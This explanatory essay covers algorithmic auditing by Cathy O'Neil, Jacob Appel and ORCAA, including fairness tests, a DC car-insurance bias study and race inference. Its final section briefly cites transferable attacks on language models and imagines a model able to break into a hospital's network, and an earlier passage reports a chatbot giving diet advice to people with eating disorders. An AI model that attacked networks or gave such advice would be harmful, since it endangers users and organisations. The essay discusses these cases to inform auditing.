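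The feed itself is harder to classify. The Ninth Circuit suggested in 2025 that an algorithm which responds only to users' behaviour is probably not expressive, and so might not count as speech. A year earlier, the Third Circuit had called TikTok's recommendations the company's own speech, which meant that Section 230 did not protect them. Costello and colleagues treat both rulings as openings for plaintiffs, but a plaintiff would struggle to use both, because if the feed is TikTok's own speech, the company loses its Section 230 defence but can claim First Amendment protection.

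The primer's main proposal is an independent risk audit. An outside auditor would use anonymous data the platform already collects to measure, for instance, how quickly a feed shifts from general-interest to extreme content, with separate results for vulnerable groups such as young women. A regulator would set limits, and the platform could decide how to stay within them. For example, girls who pause on one diet video might see 2 extreme dieting videos in their next 100, and 15 in 100 a week later. If the limit were 5, the platform could, for instance, change its ranking or reset the feed each night.

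A Massachusetts bill, S.51, would require such audits and make platforms publish the results. The bill was before the state senate's Ways and Means Committee when the primer appeared.

Two legal problems remain. To count extreme dieting videos, an auditor has to judge what the videos convey, so a limit on them looks more like content regulation than a limit on late-night notifications would. And in 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California rule that required platforms to report how their designs might harm children, because it compelled them to speak. Costello and colleagues argue that audits would leave platforms free to carry any viewpoint. That argument answers the objection about censorship better than the one about compelled speech, especially if the law also requires publication.

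The scientific case is incomplete too. According to the primer, it is well established that features such as autoplay keep people online longer, but the evidence on long-term mental health is still developing. An audit could show that a feed pushed girls towards extreme dieting videos, but showing that the videos made them ill would require a comparison with similar girls who hadn't seen them.

### Who pays the auditor

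A company that commissions an audit can influence the outcome without asking anyone to lie. ORCAA examines one use case at a time, so a vendor could submit its hiring software for the least risky use and then advertise the whole product as audited. It could also choose an easy test or keep an embarrassing report private. *Let's Do the Science! Talking Algorithms with Cathy O'Neill* (Frazier and O'Neil, 2026) discusses how auditing can create a false sense of security.

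O'Neil had seen something similar in finance. Banks measured their exposure with "value at risk", for example the loss they expected not to exceed on 95 days out of 100. The figure does not show how bad the other five days could be, so a trader could keep it low with bets that usually paid a little and occasionally lost a lot. Rating agencies, which took their fees from the issuers, gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed. O'Neil says she wanted algorithmic auditing to have better standards.

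She told SuperDataScience that some of her competitors will write whatever a client wants to hear for a low fee, and that she charges more because she is thorough. She has an obvious interest in saying so, but a client who wants the cheapest favourable report would indeed avoid a strict auditor. She wants auditors to publish their methods, including their code, even when the results stay private. Outsiders could then spot a weak test.

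Publishing the results, as S.51 would require, deals with that problem. But the auditor still isn't independent if the platform can replace a strict firm with a lenient one, and the primer does not settle who would choose or pay the auditors. ORCAA would probably gain work from compulsory audits. The primer was funded by an endowment of the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, although its authors declare no financial conflicts of interest.

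ORCAA also advises companies on governing their AI and helps them design systems to monitor it, which raises a related difficulty. If ORCAA later audited one of those companies, it would be checking its own work.

When an attorney general pays, the company under investigation loses its influence over the auditor, but the new client usually hopes to find wrongdoing. O'Neil also has strong expectations of her own. In the 2026 podcast she predicted that the data would not support the idea that chatbots help anxious children, though she acknowledged that she did not yet have the data. She may well be right. If the question reaches court, the chatbot company can hire its own expert to check her analysis, whereas a job applicant rejected by an audited program usually has no chance to have the audit checked.

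## Appel's auditing methods and public positions (2022 to 2026)

Appel and O'Neil begin an audit by asking whom the software could hurt and how, rather than by examining its code. They then look for data that would reveal the harm. *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*, which Appel wrote with O'Neil and Tyner-Monroe for MIT Sloan Management Review in 2024, recommends this approach even for software that its own engineers can't fully explain.

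### The Ethical Matrix

ORCAA's Ethical Matrix has a row for each group that a system affects and a column for each concern. O'Neil based it on a framework by the bioethicist Ben Mepham. According to *Algorithm Audits* (2025), a set of slides on the California State Assembly's website, auditors list the groups inside and outside the company, ask for their concrete legal or ethical concerns, and colour the cells to mark the most serious risks. They then design a statistical test and a remedy for each of those risks.

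The 2024 article sketches a matrix for a chatbot. The National Eating Disorders Association had put one on its website to help with prevention but, as O'Neil told the US Senate, it started giving out diet and weight-loss advice. A matrix for such a chatbot might begin like this, with invented ratings:

| | Harmful advice | Missed emergency | Leaked conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with an eating disorder | High | High | High |
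| Their families | Medium | High | Low |
| The association | High | High | Medium |

An auditor could test the first cell by sending the chatbot 500 messages like those a person with anorexia might write and counting the replies that recommend eating less. An ordinary accuracy test could miss the problem because the same advice might be sound for another reader.

Appel and his co-authors call their sketch a thought experiment because they imagined the groups and their worries. A real matrix requires interviews, and it will still omit any harm that no interviewee thought of, so its completeness depends on whom the auditors invite.

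Each use of an algorithm needs its own matrix. In *Auditing as policy* (2023), a memo for the OECD's competition committee, O'Neil imagines a score that predicts diabetes. A doctor could use it to keep a patient well, while an employer could use it as a pretext not to hire the same person.

### Dials and red lines

Once auditors know which harms matter, they need to detect them while the system is running. Appel explained this to Cantarini and David in December 2023 by comparing an AI system to an aircraft. A pilot needs gauges for what can go wrong in flight, and each gauge needs a red line. A train or a car needs different gauges because it fails in different ways.

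O'Neil's OECD memo describes a hiring program that scores applicants from 1 to 100 and sorts them into low, medium and high tiers, from which managers choose people to interview. To watch for bias against women, an employer could track women's average score, their share of each tier, or the proportion who get interviews. These measures can give different results. For example, if men's scores are more spread out, men and women could have the same average while men fill most of the top tier. Only the interview rate would reflect bias in the managers' choices.

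Someone also has to decide who monitors the measurements, how often, and what happens when one passes its limit. *Algorithm Audits* uses Meta's settlement with the US Justice Department over housing adverts as a case study. The settlement compares the people eligible to see an advert with those who actually see it. Suppose women make up 50% of the eligible audience and 42% of the actual one. The actual audience would have to shift by eight percentage points to match the eligible one. Statisticians call this quantity the earth mover's distance. The targets tighten over time, and an independent monitor checks the results.

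Appel also used the cockpit comparison to explain why he doubted that one AI standard could work worldwide. He said countries might agree on how to design a cockpit, but not on a single set of dials. Brazil and the United States don't divide people into the same racial groups, so even a shared rule that training data should represent everyone would require different numbers in each country. He hoped that countries, like the American states, would learn from one another's rules.

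Appel also thought broad principles against discrimination were not enough. Data scientists often release a product before anyone checks whether it complies with the law, and the person who does check may not know what the law means for that product. He wanted rules specific enough for engineers to use while designing a product.

### Explainable Fairness

ORCAA has a more detailed procedure for assessing discrimination. The firm set it out in a 2022 slide deck, *Explainable Fairness*, and O'Neil and colleagues published it in the *West Virginia Law Review* in 2024. The procedure's basic rule is that no group should do better than another on average unless a valid reason accounts for the difference.

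The auditor first chooses an outcome, such as the interest rate on a student loan, then finds out or estimates each person's race or sex and compares the outcome across groups. If there is a gap, the company can propose legitimate factors, which are traits outside the protected classes that might justify it, such as an applicant's salary. The auditor then measures the gap again among people who are alike in the accepted factors. If a large gap remains, the company can't explain it.

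ORCAA gives the example of men who get more interviews because they have more experience. Suppose an employer interviews 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants. It interviews 40% of people with five years' experience and 10% of everyone else, regardless of sex. Two-thirds of the men have that experience but only a third of the women, which accounts for the whole gap. Whether the result is fair depends on whether the job really needs five years' experience.

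ORCAA hoped that regulators would apply the same test to a whole industry, find the companies with the largest unexplained gaps, and raise the standard over time. The slides suggest using Pilot, a testing platform that ORCAA sells, to find these companies.

### A worked example from car insurance

The slides apply the procedure to car insurance. The outcome is the loss ratio, the claims an insurer pays divided by the premiums it charges. A premium has to cover losses, expenses and profit, so:

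loss ratio = losses ÷ premium = 1 − (expenses ÷ premium) − (profit ÷ premium)

This measure allows insurers to charge riskier drivers more. If a group's claims and premiums both double, its loss ratio stays the same. A low ratio means drivers get little back for their money, because the insurer either spends more serving them or makes more profit from them. ORCAA accepted that expenses might legitimately differ by race, but thought profit probably couldn't legitimately do so.

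All the numbers in the rest of this example are invented. Suppose that for every $100 in premiums, insurers pay $70 in claims to white, Asian and Pacific Islander drivers, whom the slides group together, and $60 to everyone else. Expenses take $20 from the first group's premiums and $24 from the second's, which leaves profits of $10 and $16. The auditor fits a linear regression to the individual policies:

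loss ratio = c + β₁ × race

Race is 1 for the first group and 0 for the second. Here c is 0.60 and β₁ is 0.10, a gap of ten cents per dollar of premium. If β₁ had been very small or statistically insignificant, the audit would have ended there.

The insurer now proposes two legitimate factors, the driver's credit-based insurance score and the value of the car. Each has to pass a balancing test based on R², the share of the variation in one quantity that another quantity predicts:

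(R² of the factor predicting the loss ratio) ÷ (R² of race predicting the factor)

A useful factor that reveals little about race will get a high result.

| Proposed factor | R², factor predicting loss ratio | R², race predicting factor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score | 0.002 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Car value | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

ORCAA left the thresholds unspecified, labeling them x, y and z. Suppose the regulator requires a result of at least 0.05 (x) and allows race to explain no more than 0.05 of the variation in any factor (y). The credit score then fails both tests, and the car's value passes. The third threshold, z, limits how well all the accepted factors together can predict race, since factors that are weak predictors individually may be a strong predictor in combination.

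The auditor then runs the regression again:

loss ratio = c + β₁ × race + β₂ × car value

If the car's value accounts for the difference in expenses, β₁ falls from 0.10 to 0.06. The remaining six cents are extra profit from the second group, and the insurer has no accepted explanation for them.

The R² values in the first column are tiny because most drivers make no claim in a given year, so nothing predicts an individual policy's losses well. Credit scores don't depend on that kind of luck, and race can predict them much better. A regulator therefore couldn't treat 1 as the natural pass mark. The same randomness could help a small insurer, whose six-cent gap might be statistically insignificant only because the insurer had few policies.

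Two comments Appel left on the slides, dated 31 May 2022, show that the test was unfinished. He expected insurers to insist on using the car's value as a factor, because some costs are the same for every policy. For example, a minimum commission for the agent takes a larger share of a low premium. He thought ORCAA would have to allow such factors "even if they are highly correlated with race". He suggested that a factor should perhaps count if it clearly causes higher expenses, but wrote that "we need to figure this out". In the other comment, he wrote that a different measure could replace R².

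### Washington's drivers

The District of Columbia's Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking (DISB) hired ORCAA to try a version of this on real policies from 2019 to 2021. DISB's *Evaluating Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance*, released in November 2024, puts the average annual premium at $1,031 for black drivers and $705 for white drivers, a gap of $326. When ORCAA accounted for age, driving record, coverage limits and other factors, the gap fell to $271, so these factors explained about a sixth of the original gap.

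But DISB had made the premium its main outcome instead of the loss ratio, because drivers care about the price and the data were more complete. Where ORCAA could match claims to premiums, black drivers paid 44% more than white drivers, but their losses were 138% higher. Insurers had paid out 60 cents per dollar of premium for black drivers and 36 cents for white drivers, so white drivers were getting the worse deal by loss ratio, the measure in ORCAA's slides.

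Both sides found support in the study. Insurers had not overcharged black drivers relative to their claims, but black drivers still paid much more for insurance. Carrier Management (2024) reported that the industry was quick to say the study confirmed that prices were not unfairly discriminatory. A director at the Consumer Federation of America, quoted in the group's *Landmark Washington Report on Unintentional Bias Finds Racial Premium Gap* (2024), wanted the study to lead to changes in a market where the law requires every driver to buy insurance.

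The American Academy of Actuaries (2024), commenting on a draft, had objected that a higher average premium is not in itself a harm, and asked DISB to define "harm". It also wanted more factors, such as annual mileage and vehicle type, and thought that three broad categories of driving record were too crude when insurers add a surcharge for each accident. DISB explains in its final report that insurers record driving histories differently, so it needed broad categories to combine their data. DISB also says it never meant the study to be actuarial. It had already approved the insurers' rates, and wanted to know whether factors that were acceptable individually added up to a burden on one group.

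DISB had not collected credit scores or the value of the car, the factor Appel had expected insurers to insist on. It also did not set a threshold or run the balancing test, which it left for a future project. The study showed that ORCAA could measure a gap across a whole market, but it did not settle which explanations a regulator should accept.

### Guessing people's race

Insurers don't record race, so ORCAA estimated it from names and addresses. Suppose that, based on surname, the odds that a driver is black rather than white are 60 to 40, and that a black resident of the city is three times as likely as a white one to live on the driver's block. The combined odds are 180 to 40, or an 82% chance that the driver is black. ORCAA also used first names, and then assigned each driver the most likely race.

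Among 100 drivers with an 82% probability, about 18 will get the wrong label. The method is more likely to mislabel a black driver as white in a mostly white neighbourhood, where incomes may be higher, so the measured gap could be too large or too small. ORCAA conceded in its slides that no method is perfect. DISB argues that the probabilities are right on average even when individual guesses are wrong, and that federal regulators use a similar method.

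For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how American lenders test for discrimination. Regulators accepted inferred race despite its known limits, which made testing possible for many lenders. This also gave lenders a reason not to ask borrowers their race, so they never collected better data.

Leaving applicants out of an audit can be worse. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues studied 116 bias audits of hiring tools under New York's Local Law 144 and found that 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, but the employer doesn't know the sex of another 50 applicants. Without those 50, women's selection rate is 90% of men's. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, it would be 60%. Gerchick and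 colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios between groups' selection rates could fall below four-fifths, a common warning level for discrimination, in this kind of worst case. If the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28%.

ORCAA offers to fill such gaps by inferring race and sex, which would narrow that range but mislabel some people. Inference couldn't fix the audits that used no real applicants, at least one of which relied on scores from a random number generator. Other audits pooled data from several employers, and readers often couldn't tell how much came from the employer that posted the audit. This pooling is a good reason to examine one specific use, as Appel insists.

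### Accepted reasons and pass marks

A legitimate factor can hide discrimination. DISB accepted driving records as an explanation for higher premiums, but admitted it didn't know whether black and Hispanic drivers had more infractions because they drove differently or because the police treated them differently. If the police are the reason, accounting for driving records leaves part of the unfairness out of the measurement.

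ORCAA's safeguard is the balancing test, which limits how closely a factor can track race. But the test also favors factors that predict the outcome, and a biased factor may predict a biased outcome very well. Tech Policy Press' *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (2026) describes a health care algorithm that used patients' past costs to judge how ill they were. This seemingly neutral measure hid the fact that black patients were sicker.

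One lender in Black and colleagues' study considered a model low-risk if it didn't widen the existing gap in default rates between black and white borrowers. Several interviewees described fair-lending work that consisted largely of documents justifying a gap to the regulator.

Many lenders also searched for another model that was nearly as accurate and had a smaller gap, though some wouldn't accept any loss of accuracy. ORCAA's 2022 outline doesn't include that search, and I think it should. Even if experience explains why an employer interviews fewer women, the employer might find equally good staff with a smaller gap by choosing candidates differently.

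Someone must also decide how large a gap is too large. Draft insurance rules in Colorado, which Appel and his co-authors cite in the 2024 article, called for further tests if approval rates differed by more than five percentage points and the difference was statistically significant. The four-fifths rule, which federal officials use as a rough guide in hiring, checks whether the lower rate is at least 80% of the higher one. If a company approves 90% of one group and 84% of another, the six-point gap exceeds Colorado's limit, but the ratio of 0.93 satisfies the four-fifths rule. If the rates are 10% and 6%, the four-point gap is within Colorado's limit, but the ratio of 0.6 fails the four-fifths rule.

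No calculation can show which rule is fairer. ORCAA leaves that choice to regulators, but its method requires them to state it. Some of the people Black and colleagues interviewed wanted the regulator to set a number, while others had used the lack of one to try better methods. Both groups agreed that lenders did fairness work mainly because examiners checked it. The federal consumer finance regulator has since removed liability for unintended disparities from its main lending rule, so lenders now have less reason to continue.

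Holli Sargeant, who wrote the law review article with O'Neil and Appel, also co-wrote *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2024), which criticises a narrow reliance on unequal outcomes as evidence of discrimination. This is compatible with ORCAA's procedure, in which a gap in outcomes prompts further inquiry.

### Language models and existential risk

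Appel told Cantarini and David in 2023 that he didn't think anyone could audit ChatGPT, because people use it for too many things. It can write an employee's review, summarise Reddit comments or help a doctor with a diagnosis, and each use endangers different people. An audit of the underlying model "might show you something", he said, but it would never cover all the risks of any one use. He worried that the discussion of AI safety was happening at the wrong level, largely among people at the companies that build the models. He and his co-authors took the same position in 2024 and recommended starting with the highest-stakes uses.

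Appel was right that a general test can't replace an audit of a particular use. A high score on a medical exam wouldn't show whether a hospital's software leaves out women's symptoms when it summarises patient notes.

But an audit of that software wouldn't reveal whether the model behind it could break into the hospital's network. A developer needs to know that before release, when most of the model's uses don't exist yet and can't be audited. Some weaknesses also belong to the model itself. The article in MIT Sloan Management Review cites research by Zou and colleagues (2023) on attacks that transfer between language models. An attack that works on a model could threaten every product built on that model, and testing the model once is quicker than finding the problem separately in each product.

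O'Neil's OECD memo offers a way to partly reconcile the two approaches. O'Neil accepts that nobody can audit ChatGPT comprehensively, and proposes examining the most serious pairs of victim and harm one at a time. A company and a break-in are one such pair. A developer could test a model for that danger before release, even though no customer would submit such a use to an auditor.

In the same interview, Appel described a split between people who worry that AI could wipe out humanity and people who worry about its effects on bail, jobs, college places and credit. He put ORCAA closer to the second group. He said existential risk deserved some thought but got too much attention, while everyday harms got too little. He also objected that the technology executives who signed the 2023 letter calling for a moratorium on advanced AI were presenting themselves as the only people able to fix a problem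 they had created. He said this kept the discussion inside Silicon Valley and shut out the people most likely to suffer harm, though he didn't know whether anyone intended it.

His complaint is about who takes part and what gets attention, and it doesn't address how likely a catastrophe is. Some risks also fall between everyday harm and catastrophe. A model that could break into a company's network would hurt ordinary people without threatening humanity, and the customers whose records it could steal belong in an Ethical Matrix as much as rejected job applicants do.

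No later public statement by Appel on existential risk has come to light. ORCAA became an inaugural member of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium. Its affiliates include the science journalist Adam Becker, who wrote a book attacking technology billionaires' ideas about the future of AI and humanity.
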